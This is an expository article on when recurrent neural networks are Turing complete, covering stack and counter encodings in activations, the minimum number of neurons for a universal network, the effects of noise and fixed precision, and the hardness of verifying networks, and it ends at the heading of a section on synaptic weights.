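# Turing completeness of neural networks with synaptic plasticity and with external memory

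## What it means for a neural network to be Turing complete

A class of computing devices is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some device in the class can simulate that machine. Alan Turing described these machines in 1936 as a model of calculation by fixed rules, and according to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis they can carry out any algorithm. Nearly all programming languages are Turing complete, if one ignores the limited memory of real computers.

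An artificial neural network is made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron holds a number and recomputes it from the numbers in the neurons that feed into it, multiplied by the weights of the connections. In the most familiar networks, the weights stay the same after training, and only the numbers in the neurons change. Networks with synaptic plasticity also change their weights while they run. Networks with an external memory read from and write to a separate store. Researchers have proved Turing completeness for some networks of each kind, but the proofs make different assumptions about what may grow during a computation, so two similarly worded claims can mean different things.

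### Automata, tapes, stacks and counters

A finite automaton has finitely many states and no other memory. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called the regular languages. An automaton with two states can check whether a string contains an even number of b's, but no finite automaton can check whether a string consists of some a's followed by equally many b's, because it would have to remember the number of a's, which has no upper limit.

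A Turing machine is a finite automaton plus an unbounded tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step, its head reads the symbol in one cell. A finite table $\delta: Q \times \Gamma \to Q \times \Gamma \times \{L, R\}$ maps the current state and that symbol to the next state, the symbol to write in the cell, and the direction to move the head by one cell. Here $Q$ is the set of states and $\Gamma$ is the set of tape symbols, one of which is the blank. The machine begins in a start state and halts when it enters a final state. Its configuration is its current state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head.

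A stack machine is a finite automaton with one or more stacks. A stack is a list on which the machine can push a symbol onto the top or pop the top symbol off, but it cannot read the symbols underneath. With one stack, the machine is more powerful than a finite automaton and can match a's against b's by pushing for each a and popping for each b, but it is still less powerful than a Turing machine. Adding a second stack makes it Turing complete, because the two stacks together can serve as a tape.

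*Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) splits the tape into two strings. The left string holds the symbol under the head and everything to its left, and the right string holds everything to the right of the head. Both start with the symbol nearest the head. For example, if the tape holds a b c d and the head is on c, the left string is c b a and the right string is d. If the machine writes x and moves right, the left string becomes d x b a and the right string becomes empty. After two moves to the left, the left string is b a and the right string is x d.

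| Action | Tape, head in parentheses | Left stack, top first | Right stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a b (c) d | c b a | d |
| Write x | a b (x) d | x b a | d |
| Move right | a b x (d) | d x b a | empty |
| Move left | a b (x) d | x b a | d |
| Move left | a (b) x d | b a | x d |

Every move pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other. If the head moves past the written part of the tape, the stack to be popped is empty and the machine supplies a blank. *Overhead-Free Computation, DCFLs, and CFLs* keeps the symbol under the head on the other stack, which works equally well. The equivalence holds only if the stacks can grow without limit.

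A counter machine has even simpler storage. It is a finite automaton with counters, each holding a non-negative whole number, and it can only add one to a counter, subtract one or test for zero. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two counters are nevertheless enough for Turing completeness. Four counters can simulate two stacks, because a stack of bits can be read as a binary number with the top bit as the last digit. Pushing a 0 doubles the number, pushing a 1 doubles it and adds one, and popping halves it, with the popped bit as the remainder. To double a number, the machine repeatedly subtracts one from its counter and adds two to a spare counter until the first reaches zero. Two counters can in turn simulate these four. One holds the four values $a, b, c, d$ as the single number $2^a 3^b 5^c 7^d$, and the other is a spare. Adding one to $b$ then means multiplying by 3, and $c$ is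 zero exactly when division by 5 leaves a remainder.

This way of computing is extremely slow. Ten bits on one stack can represent 1,023, so the packed number can reach $2^{1023}$, which has more than 300 digits, and the machine changes it by only one at a time. The input must also be supplied in packed form, because a two-counter machine that starts with a plain number $N$ cannot compute $2^N$.

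### Simulation

The networks that matter most here are recurrent, meaning that neurons feed back into one another and the network updates itself over and over. With $n$ neurons the update is

$$x(t+1) = f(Wx(t) + b).$$

Here $x(t)$ lists the $n$ neuron values at time $t$, $W$ is the table of weights, $b$ holds one constant per neuron, and the activation function $f$ acts on each neuron separately. A network that receives input as it runs has one more term inside the parentheses for the current input symbol.

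Such a network manipulates numbers, while a Turing machine manipulates symbols, so a claim of simulation has to come with a translation. Write $P$ for one step of the Turing machine and $T$ for one update of the network. A simulation then consists of an encoding $\rho$, which assigns a different list of neuron values to every configuration, and a fixed number $k$ such that for every configuration $c$

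$$\rho^{-1}(T^k(\rho(c))) = P(c).$$

A network simulates a Turing machine step by step if encoding a configuration, updating the network $k$ times and decoding the result gives the configuration the machine would reach in one step. Chung and Siegelmann prove this with $k = 3$ for networks that store the tape in the digits of rational-number activations. In the first update, a group of neurons identifies the combination of state and scanned symbol. The second update sets the new state and puts the shifted tape into a buffer, and the third copies the buffer back. Because this holds for every configuration, not just starting ones, $3t$ updates reproduce $t$ machine steps without any decoding and re-encoding in between.

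The update rule produces an $x(t+1)$ for every $t$, so halting has to be defined by convention. Chung and Siegelmann update the network until the neurons that encode the Turing machine's state encode a final state, and then read off the tape. If the Turing machine runs forever, those neurons never encode a final state.

The definition allows an encoder that solves the problem itself, which would make any network look powerful, so a convincing proof uses one that only transcribes symbols. (The packed input of a two-counter machine departs slightly from this standard, since raising 2 to the power $N$ is easy but goes beyond transcription.) Claims about running time also need care. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that "linear time" in the classic proof for rational-valued networks means linear in the running time of the simulated machine. The number of updates has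 no upper limit, whereas recurrent networks in deep learning normally make one update per input symbol and then must produce their output. Some constructions also replace the fixed $k$ with a number of updates per machine step that grows with the tape. They are slower but still Turing complete.

### One network, or one for each machine, or one for each length

"These networks are Turing complete" can stand for any of the following:

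- *A universal network.* One network with one set of weights runs every program, and the program is part of its initial state.
- *One network per machine.* Every Turing machine has a network of its own, which simulates it on inputs of all lengths.
- *One network per length.* Every Turing machine has a whole series of networks, and each of them simulates it only while the tape or the input stays within a certain length.

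A collection of neural networks is Turing complete if, for every function that a Turing machine can compute, a single network in the collection computes that function. This is the standard definition, which *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) states for any collection of objects. It implies that each network must accept inputs of unbounded length.

A universal network sounds like a far bolder claim, but it comes almost for free. There are universal Turing machines, which read a description of another machine from their tape and imitate it, a fact on which *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) also builds in the case of language models. A theorem that gives every Turing machine a network therefore gives one to the universal machines too. In Chung and Siegelmann's construction a machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Gamma|$ symbols needs

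$$2|\Gamma| + \lceil \log_2 |Q| \rceil + |Q||\Gamma| + 5$$

neurons. Neary and Woods had found a universal machine with six states and four symbols, and for it the formula gives 8 + 3 + 24 + 5 = 40. That single 40-neuron network runs every program, though slowly: a computation of $t$ steps can take it on the order of $t^6$.

Giving one network per length is a different sort of claim, because each network in the series has a bounded tape and is therefore only a large finite automaton. Chung and Siegelmann also prove a result of this kind, in which a tape of $F$ cells takes a number of neurons proportional to $F/p$ if every neuron holds at most $p$ symbols' worth of digits. A series of networks can also be more powerful than any Turing machine. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) gives the argument for families of devices in general. For any set of whole numbers,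 there is a family whose $n$th device answers yes to the string of $n$ ones if $n$ is in the set, and no otherwise. Each device is trivial, but together they decide the set. There are uncountably many such sets and only countably many Turing machines, so most of these families decide a set that no Turing machine can.

A family of devices, one for each $n$, can compute functions that no Turing machine can, because no algorithm is required to produce the $n$th device from $n$. If a program does generate the networks, as one could with Chung and Siegelmann's construction, a Turing machine can compute anything the family computes. The Turing-complete system is then the program together with the networks it builds, not any single network.

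Much of the recent argument over this concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) complain that many published proofs take a Turing machine and a length limit $n$ and build a transformer that depends on $n$. Cui and colleagues make the same complaint and compare such results to a 1972 theorem by Savage, which nobody takes as proof that Boolean circuits are Turing complete. The theorem states that any problem a Turing machine decides in time $T(n)$ has, for each input length $n$, a circuit of size at most proportional to $T(n)^2$.

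Cui and colleagues go further and also count an increase in numerical precision as a change of model. This is right as a description of hardware, since deployed models use numbers of a fixed width, but it seems too strict as a definition. The 40-neuron network has the same weights for every input, and a longer tape only adds digits to the neurons that store it. A Turing machine likewise remains the same machine when it uses more tape on longer inputs. A better test is whether one finite description, written down in advance, determines what the device does at every input length.

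### Threshold neurons give only finite automata

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the oldest of these models in 1943. Their neurons either fire or stay quiet, so $f$ is a step function that equals 1 if its argument is above zero and 0 otherwise. In their historical survey *On Super-Turing Neural Computation*, Cabessa and Villa (2015) credit Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky with proving that recurrent networks of these neurons have exactly the power of finite automata.

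Networks of threshold neurons have no more power than finite automata. A network of $n$ such neurons has at most $2^n$ firing patterns, and the current pattern and input determine the next pattern, so the patterns are the states of a finite automaton. Cabessa and Villa (2014) observe in *An Attractor-Based Complexity Measurement for Boolean Recurrent Neural Networks* that threshold networks with real-number weights can do no more than those with rational weights.

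To prove the converse, one has to build a network for any given automaton. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) present Minsky's construction, which uses one neuron for each pair of a state and an input symbol. The neuron $(q, y)$ fires when the automaton has just entered state $q$ by reading $y$. For example, an automaton that tracks whether the number of b's in a string of a's and b's is even or odd has two states and two input symbols, so its network has four neurons. If the count is even and the next symbol is b, the neuron $(\text{odd}, b)$ fires.

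1. The neuron that is now firing sends 1 to every pair that could come next from the state "even". These are (even, a) and (odd, b).
2. The input b sends 1 to every pair that ends in b, which means (even, b) and (odd, b).
3. Every neuron has a constant of −1. The totals are 0 for (even, a), 0 for (even, b), −1 for (odd, a) and 1 for (odd, b).

Only (odd, b) is above zero, so only that neuron fires, and the network has made the right transition. The constant of −1 makes each neuron an AND gate, which fires only if it receives input from both the old state and the new symbol. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) extends the equivalence to networks that assign probabilities to strings. These networks correspond to deterministic automata with probabilities on their transitions.

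Minsky's networks are larger than they need to be. In 1995, Piotr Indyk found a construction in which the number of neurons grows only with the square root of the number of states, and proved that no construction can do better in general. Although $n$ neurons have $2^n$ patterns, they cannot implement every automaton with $2^n$ states, because a weighted sum followed by a threshold can produce only some of the possible tables of transitions between those patterns.

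### Something has to grow

The upper limit on threshold networks also applies to networks whose neurons can take any finite number of values. If each of $n$ neurons holds $p$ bits, the network has at most $2^{np}$ states, whatever its activation function and however it got its weights, so it is still a finite automaton. Such a network cannot recognise exactly those strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Given more than $2^{np}$ strings of a's of different lengths, two of them, with lengths $i$ and $j$, must leave the network in the same state. If it accepts $i$ a's followed by $i$ b's, it therefore also wrongly accepts $j$ a's followed by $i$ b's. Cui and colleagues list other tasks that no finite-state system can do, including recognising palindromes around a central marker and checking binary additions of any length. Without input, the network must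 return to an earlier state within $2^{np}$ updates and then cycle forever.

Allowing $m$ weights of $r$ bits each to change raises the maximum number of states to $2^{np+mr}$, so changeable weights alone still leave the network with finitely many states.

A network of forty 64-bit neurons has $2^{2560}$ states, or about $10^{770}$. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* notes that every recurrent network running on a computer with finite-precision arithmetic is a finite automaton, though possibly a huge one. The computer itself is also a finite automaton. Turing completeness is therefore a property of the idealised design, and concerns what one fixed set of rules could compute with unlimited memory.

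So a Turing-complete network needs some quantity without a ceiling. Chung and Siegelmann name three (the precision of neurons, their number, and a separate memory module), and work on plastic networks and language models adds two more. The full list of candidates is:

- The digits in each neuron. A fixed, small set of neurons stores the tape as longer and longer fractions.
- The digits in each weight. The neurons can stay simple, but some connection strengths have to take unboundedly many values, as the counters of a counter machine do.
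- The number of neurons. Turing himself considered this option in a 1948 report, where he described networks of NAND gates that could simulate his machine if they had infinitely many cells.
- The cells of a memory outside the network, such as a stack or a bank of storage that the network reads and writes.
- The length of a text that the network writes and later reads back.

In each case the resource must be unbounded, which is a weaker requirement than being infinite. A Turing machine's tape has only finitely many written cells at any step, since the machine starts with a finite input and writes one cell per step. The machine only needs another cell to be available whenever the head moves to it. Likewise, unbounded precision means that every stored number has finitely many digits at any moment, but no fixed number of digits is enough for all computations.

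Infinite precision is a much stronger assumption, because a single weight with infinitely many arbitrary digits can hold an infinite table of answers. Cabessa and Villa recount Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's theorem that recurrent networks with real-number weights match Turing machines with advice, an extra string that depends only on the input's length and need not be computable. This is the same loophole as allowing a different network for each input length, except that the digits of the weights encode the whole uncomputable series. Infinitely many neurons carry the same risk if each may have its own arbitrary weights. If a single finite rule fixes all the connections and almost all the neurons start out inactive, the extra neurons are equivalent to a Turing machine's blank tape.

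## Storing the tape in neuron activations

A network with a fixed set of neurons and fixed weights can be Turing complete if its neurons hold fractions with no limit on the number of digits. Jordan Pollack proposed such a network in his 1987 doctoral thesis. It combined linear and threshold neurons, and it multiplied neuron values together as well as adding them. Pollack conjectured that the multiplications were necessary, but Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that they are not. Their neurons all use weighted sums and the same activation function, the saturated-linear function $\sigma$, which returns 0 for inputs below 0, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself otherwise. The weights are rational, because arbitrary real weights would let the networks compute functions that no Turing machine can.

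### A stack in a single number

Since two stacks can serve as a tape, it is enough to store two stacks. Siegelmann and Sontag store each stack of bits as a fraction between 0 and 1, written in base 4. A 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes right after the point. A stack $g_1 g_2 \ldots g_n$, top first, has the code

$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2g_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

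The empty stack has the code 0. Weighted sums and $\sigma$ are then enough for every stack operation:

- Read the top: $\text{top}(q) = \sigma(4q - 2)$
- Test whether the stack holds anything: $\sigma(4q)$, which is 0 for an empty stack and 1 otherwise
- Push the bit $g$: $q \to \frac{q}{4} + \frac{2g+1}{4}$
- Pop: $q \to 4q - 2\,\text{top}(q) - 1$

Pushing moves all the digits one place to the right and puts the new digit in the free place. Popping moves them one place to the left and subtracts the digit that has crossed the point. For example, the stack 0110 has the digits 1, 3, 3, 1, so its code is 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 + 1/256 = 125/256. Popping it until it is empty gives these values:

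| Stack, top first | $q$ | $4q - 2$ | Top | $q$ after popping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 125/256 | −3/64 | 0 | 61/64 |
| 110 | 61/64 | 29/16 | 1 | 13/16 |
| 10 | 13/16 | 5/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Pushing a 1 onto 0110 instead gives 125/1024 + 3/4 = 893/1024, whose base-4 digits are 3, 1, 3, 3, 1.

The code leaves two digits unused, which lets the neuron read the top symbol without error. If the top symbol is 0, then $q$ is at least 1/4 and below 1/2, even if every symbol underneath is a 1. If the top symbol is 1, then $q$ is at least 3/4. No stack has a code from 1/2 up to 3/4, the interval where $\sigma(4q-2)$ rises from 0 to 1, so the neuron returns exactly 0 or exactly 1 for every valid code, however long the stack. The emptiness test uses the gap between 0 and 1/4 in the same way.

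Ordinary binary fractions have no such gaps. A 0 on top of a thousand 1s would have a code just under 1/2, and a 1 on top of a thousand 0s would have the code 1/2. To read the top symbol, a neuron would have to jump from 0 to 1 between numbers that can be arbitrarily close together, which it cannot do because $\sigma$ is continuous. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that base 2 even gives two different infinite tapes the same number, because 0.0111… equals 0.1. The valid base-4 codes form a set like the Cantor set, with gaps at every scale, so after each pop a gap still separates the codes with 0 on top from those with 1 on top.

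### From two stacks to a network

At each step the machine's control decides whether to push, pop or leave each stack alone. One could write this as a sum of products, in which a signal of 0 or 1 multiplies each possible new value of $q$ and only one signal is 1. Pollack's network could carry out such multiplications directly. Siegelmann and Sontag replace them with the identity

$$r\,q = \sigma(q + r - 1),$$

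which holds whenever $r$ is 0 or 1 and $q$ is between 0 and 1. If $r$ is 1, the right-hand side is $q$. If $r$ is 0, the argument is at most 0 and $\sigma$ returns 0. A strong negative input can thus switch a value off without any multiplication. For instance, if a control signal $c$ is 1 for "pop" and 0 for "leave alone", the new value of the stack is

$$\sigma\big[\,\sigma(4q - 2\,\text{top}(q) + 3c - 4) + \sigma(q - c)\,\big].$$

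For the stack 0110 and $c = 1$, the first inner term is 61/64 and the second is 0. For $c = 0$, the first is 0 and the second is the old value, 125/256.

The same trick turns a product of several bits into an AND gate: add up $k$ bits, subtract $k - 1$ and apply $\sigma$. The control's decision depends on its state and on four readings, the top symbol of each stack and whether each stack is empty, and a weighted sum of such AND gates can express any rule that depends on four bits. One step of the stack machine then takes four updates of the network:

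1. One layer of neurons reads the tops of the stacks and tests whether the stacks are empty.
2. The next layer combines these readings with the current state in AND gates.
3. A third layer computes the next state and four candidate values for each stack (unchanged, with a 0 pushed, with a 1 pushed, and popped), of which all but one are switched off.
4. The last layer adds up the candidates, which leaves the one correct value, and feeds it back to the first layer.

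Four more neurons pass a signal around a ring to mark every fourth update, so that intermediate values do not trigger the network's halt output.

The network also encodes its own input, so no computation is hidden in an external encoder. All neurons start at 0, and the network receives the input one bit per update, last bit first, while a second input line signals that the input is still arriving. Five neurons push the arriving bits onto a stack. When the computation ends, another group pops the answer off and outputs it bit by bit. If the Turing machine takes $T$ steps on an input $w$, the network begins to output the answer after $4T$ updates plus a number proportional to the length of $w$.

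### How many neurons a universal network needs

For a two-stack machine with $s$ control states, the construction uses $12s + 50$ neurons, 16 of them for input, output and a final reset. Siegelmann and Sontag started from a universal Turing machine by Minsky with 7 states and 4 symbols. Converting it into a machine with two binary stacks increased the number of states to 84, so the construction uses 12 × 84 + 50 = 1,058 neurons. They called this estimate very conservative.

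Later papers often give 886 neurons instead of 1,058. Both figures are correct, but they come from different versions of the work. The 1992 conference paper gives 1,058 neurons, with four updates per step. In the 1995 journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag simulate machines with several stacks in real time, without the factor of four, and give 886 neurons for the universal network. Neither figure is a minimum. An earlier version, *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991), gave an upper limit of 100,000 neurons. Its network used a unary encoding, in which a number $n$ takes $n$ marks, and was exponentially slower than the machine it simulated.

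The number of neurons needed soon fell much further. *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (Siegelmann and Margenstern, 1999) reports that Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon reached 96 in 1994 and Indyk reached 25 in 1995, and it reduces the number to nine by allowing multiplication again. Its network simulates a tag system, a simple device that rewrites a word. At each step, the tag system deletes the first two letters and appends a string that depends on the first of them. Six of the nine neurons hold single bits. The other three hold fractions: the current word in base 4, the table of rules in base 6, and a power of 1/4 that marks where the word ends, so that the network can add new digits in the right place. Tag systems take many steps to imitate a Turing machine, and Siegelmann and Margenstern claim universality for their network but not efficiency.

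Against this background the 40-neuron network of Chung and Siegelmann is not the smallest. Its advantages are that it uses only weighted sums, takes three updates per machine step instead of four, and comes with a formula for the size of the network for any Turing machine. It also works with the machine's own alphabet instead of converting everything to bits. With $|\Gamma|$ tape symbols, the digits are the odd numbers from 1 to $2|\Gamma| - 1$ in base $2|\Gamma|$, which for two symbols is base 4 again. The blank has the digit 1, and every code ends in an endless row of blanks:

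$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i}{(2|\Gamma|)^i} + \frac{1}{(2|\Gamma|)^n\,(2|\Gamma| - 1)}.$$

The last term is the sum of all those blanks. It ensures that a head moving past the written part of the tape reads a blank, so the network doesn't need to test for empty stacks.

The formula $2|\Gamma| + \lceil \log_2 |Q| \rceil + |Q||\Gamma| + 5$ adds up the sizes of six groups of neurons, which *Supplementary for Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) defines. The third column is for the universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols.

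| Group | Neurons | Universal machine | What the group holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 2 | 2 | Which of the three updates comes next |
| Entry | $\lvert Q \rvert \lvert \Gamma \rvert - 1$ | 23 | The combination of state and scanned symbol |
| State | $\lceil \log_2 \lvert Q \rvert \rceil$ | 3 | The state, in binary |
| Readout | $2(\lvert \Gamma \rvert - 1)$ | 6 | The first symbol of each half of the tape |
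| Tape | 2 | 2 | The two halves of the tape |
| Temporary tape | 4 | 4 | The new halves, for a left move and for a right move |

In the first update, each entry neuron adds a signal for its state to a signal for its symbol and subtracts 1, exactly as the AND gates in Minsky's automaton network do. One combination of state and symbol needs no neuron, because inactivity in all 23 other entry neurons identifies it.

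If the head has to move left, the second update pops the first symbol off the left half of the tape by subtracting its digit and multiplying by $2|\Gamma|$. It pushes the newly written symbol onto the right half by dividing that half by $2|\Gamma|$ and adding a digit. Negative inputs hold the two temporary neurons for a right move at 0. The tape neurons have reset themselves to 0 by the end of this update. In the third update, each tape neuron is set to the sum of its temporary neurons, and the readout neurons are set to the new first symbols.

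### Smooth activation functions

All of these constructions depend on neurons that can be exactly 0 or 1. Many practical networks instead use smooth S-shaped functions, such as $2/(1 + e^{-x}) - 1$, which approaches −1 and 1 but never reaches them. A logic gate made of such neurons gives slightly different outputs for inputs that should produce the same output. These differences spread to every other neuron, including the ones that store the data.

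Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, proved that a fixed network of these neurons can nevertheless be universal. For the proof they invented the alarm clock machine, which has a fixed number of clocks that each go off at regular intervals, and a control that stays inactive until one of them does. The control then runs for a few steps, in which it checks which clocks have just gone off and may delay some of them by one tick or lengthen their periods. It then becomes inactive again without storing any information. They designed it this way because a control that always stored its state would slowly corrupt the data.

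The machine stores its memory as timing differences between clocks. A counter with the value $n$ is a clock that goes off $n$ ticks after a reference clock, and delaying the clock by one tick adds one to the counter. To compare two counters, the machine uses additional clocks whose period is one tick longer. These go off one tick later in each cycle, so they coincide with the two counters' clocks at different times, and the order shows which counter is larger.

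The network represents each clock with a pair of neurons that count up and down in opposite phases. A count of $v$ corresponds to a neuron value of about $B^{-v}$ for some constant $B$ above 2, so the network counts by multiplying or dividing the value by $B$. Separate flip-flop neurons store the direction of counting. Each has two stable values, near −1 and 1, and moves towards the nearer one.

The control's errors shrink exponentially while it is asleep, since nothing else happens then. Kilian and Siegelmann show that the errors of a whole cycle add up to less than one per cent of a counter neuron's value. When the counter returns to zero, its neuron is near 1, where a stable point pulls it back towards the right value. One designated neuron rises above 3/4 if the Turing machine halts and otherwise stays at or below 1/4.

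This slows the simulation to $2^{O(T)}$ updates for $T$ steps of the Turing machine. The proof also covers other S-shaped functions with the same general properties, so universality does not depend on the sharp corners of $\sigma$. It does depend on precision, however. Kilian and Siegelmann describe their construction as "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding, and conclude that no number of bits chosen in advance is enough to emulate every network of this type.

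### Narrow networks and verification

If a network can simulate any Turing machine, questions about its long-term behaviour can be as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given machine ever stops and which no algorithm can solve in all cases. Siegelmann and Sontag concluded in 1992 that no algorithm can decide for every saturated-linear network whether a certain neuron will ever be 0, or whether the network will settle down from a given starting point. An algorithm can answer both questions for threshold networks, because they have only finitely many states.

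Bournez and colleagues apply this to neural network verification. A verification program tries to prove that no input from a certain region leads to a forbidden output, for example that no small change to a picture alters its classification. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For a neural controller that acts repeatedly, the question is whether the system can ever reach an unsafe state.

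For every Turing machine, there is a network only four neurons wide that simulates it by feeding its output back in as the next input. These networks use the activation function $\max(0, x)$, known as ReLU. They have more than four neurons in total because each round passes through many layers, and the number of layers grows with the size of the Turing machine. The 40-neuron network has a single layer that it applies three times.

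Bournez and colleagues store the left half of the tape in the first of the four numbers, and the state together with the right half in the second. They use the third for intermediate results. These three numbers are enough for the simulation. The fourth is needed because most numbers in a box are not valid codes, as they contain digits such as 0 and 2. Such a point might enter the forbidden region even though no real computation of the machine would, and we could then conclude nothing about the machine from the verifier's answer.

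To handle this, the network checks the digits one at a time as it reads them. The fourth number stays at 0 while the digits are valid, becomes positive at the first invalid digit and never returns to 0. The network cannot instead start by converting every point of the box into a valid code, because the network is continuous. The box is connected and the valid codes have gaps everywhere, so any continuous conversion would send the entire box to a single code.

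The difficulty of verification then depends on how the question limits the number of rounds:

- With a limit written in unary, as a row of marks, the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.
- With a limit written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, the corresponding class for exponential time. A limit of 100 binary digits can allow more than $10^{29}$ rounds.
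- Without a limit, the problem is undecidable.

Verifying even a single pass through a ReLU network of width four is NP-complete. Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness at width six for smooth activation functions and a question that tolerates small errors. Making networks narrower therefore doesn't make verification tractable in general. These are worst-case results, so a particular network can still be easy to verify. The undecidability also assumes exact arithmetic. At a fixed precision the network has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would in principle always finish, though it might take impractically long.

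### The digits a tape needs

A symbol from an alphabet of size $|\Gamma|$ carries $\log_2 |\Gamma|$ bits of information, and a digit in base $2|\Gamma|$ takes $1 + \log_2 |\Gamma|$ bits, so the gaps between the codes add exactly one bit per symbol. A binary stack needs two bits per symbol, and the tape of the universal 40-neuron network needs three. A Turing machine can write on at most one new cell per step, so the number of digits grows no faster than the running time. But a tape with a million written cells requires about three million bits in two neurons.

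An ordinary floating-point number can hold only a short stack. A standard 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 symbols in base 4, and a 32-bit number has 24, enough for 12. Up to those lengths, the arithmetic is exact because 4 is a power of 2. A longer stack loses symbols from the bottom.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) provides software for trying this out. The library takes a machine's transition table and computes the weights of a network that simulates the machine, without training. For the stack construction, it lists every combination of state and stack tops with the required result, then solves the resulting linear equations. One example checks whether parentheses are balanced, with the remaining input on one stack and the unmatched opening parentheses on the other.

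Bates describes two versions of the network. One uses four layers per machine step, base 4 and 32-bit numbers, and works reliably on typical short inputs. The other uses a single layer per step but needs wider gaps, so it uses base 40. Since 40 is not a power of 2, the computer has to round from the beginning, and each pop multiplies the rounding error by 40. Bates calculates that about nine pops are reliable with 64-bit numbers, which is enough for strings of eight parentheses. The faster network is therefore much more fragile, which a comparison of only neurons and updates would not show.

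A program could avoid the problem by storing each neuron's activation as an exact fraction, using more memory as the fraction gets longer. The network would then run correctly until the computer's memory was full. However, the usual practice of measuring time in updates would understate the running time, because one update may involve arithmetic on numbers with millions of digits.

A tape with twice as many cells needs twice as much material. But if a physical neuron's voltage or firing rate represents the whole stack, the symbol at depth $k$ changes it by only about $4^{-k}$ of its range, so reading ten symbols deeper requires measuring about a million times more finely.

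### Noise

If a tape neuron is off by one millionth, the error grows as large as the neuron's whole range after ten pops, because each pop multiplies it by four and $4^{10}$ is 1,048,576. The neurons that hold the machine's state can correct small errors at every update. A neuron that computes $\sigma(3x - 1)$ turns any value up to 1/3 into exactly 0 and any value from 2/3 upwards into exactly 1. The code of a stack cannot be corrected in this way, because a slightly wrong code may be the correct code of a different stack.

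*Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, 1993) describes a weak kind of robustness in these networks. Over any finite running time, sufficiently small changes to the weights, the activation function or the updates do not affect the computation. However, the error that the network can tolerate shrinks as the running time grows, and no error above zero is small enough for all running times.

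Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small amounts of analog noise reduce such systems to the power of finite automata, whatever encoding they use, not just base-4 codes. Their model has a fixed number of analog variables in a bounded range, and after each update noise shifts the state at random, according to a probability density. For some fixed $\rho$ above zero, the system must accept every string in the language with probability at least $1/2 + \rho$ and every other string with probability at most $1/2 - \rho$.

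This is because noise blurs nearby states together. If two states lead to almost the same distribution of next states, no later behaviour can reliably distinguish them. A bounded range has room for only finitely many distinguishable states, which makes the system a finite automaton.

The network's remaining computational power depends on the type of noise. If the noise has a small enough maximum size, neurons can keep restoring their bits, and the network can still simulate any finite automaton. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it has a small chance of flipping a bit at every update. Maass and Sontag showed in 1999 that networks with this kind of noise cannot even recognise all regular languages. Siegelmann and Margenstern describe them as "definite language recognizers", which means that they decide whether to accept a string from its last $k$ symbols, for some fixed $k$. Such a network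 cannot check whether strings of arbitrary length contain an even number of b's, because every update adds another chance of error and the effect of the early symbols fades.

Noise does its damage by shifting the stored values, not simply by being random. Rational-weight networks can even gain power from a source of discrete random choices, as Cabessa and Strozecki (2023) recount in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*. These theorems rule out Turing completeness for a fixed number of noisy analog neurons that store a tape in their activity. They do not contradict Siegelmann and Sontag, who assume exact values. They also do not apply to systems that gain new neurons or memory cells as they run, since each cell can then hold a coarse value that is easy to restore.

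### Recurrent networks at fixed precision

In practice, recurrent networks have a fixed number of bits per neuron, so by the counting argument they are finite automata. Some can still use those bits much better than others. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav compared the two most popular types, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), under practical conditions, with limited precision and one update per input symbol. They found that LSTMs can count in a way that GRUs cannot.

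The difference is visible in the update rules. An LSTM has memory cells with the update

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are between 0 and 1 and the new content $g_t$ is between −1 and 1. If both gates are practically 1, the cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and can become as large as the number format allows. A GRU has the update

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\,g_t,$$

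which is a weighted average of the old value and the new content. The result always stays between −1 and 1, and the network can only make room for something new by fading out what was there before. With a counter, an LSTM can compare the number of a's with the number of b's over long strings. Later research, which Cabessa and Strozecki mention, arranged LSTMs, GRUs and related networks in a hierarchy of three levels, all of them below Turing machines. It ranks them by how much memory their state provides as the input gets longer, and by whether a finite automaton with weighted transitions could compute that state.

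Limited precision restricts a counter far less than a stack. A 32-bit floating-point number can count in steps of one up to 16,777,216, but it can hold only 12 symbols of a base-4 stack. The counter stops increasing at 16,777,216 because adding 1 rounds back to the same number.

The advantage disappears when counters replace a tape. A counter that replaces a stack of $n$ bits still needs $n$ binary digits, so it saves at most the extra bit per symbol that the gaps require, and it is exponentially slower. Its operations are simpler, though, because it never has to multiply a stored value or read an individual digit.

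## Storing counters in synaptic weights

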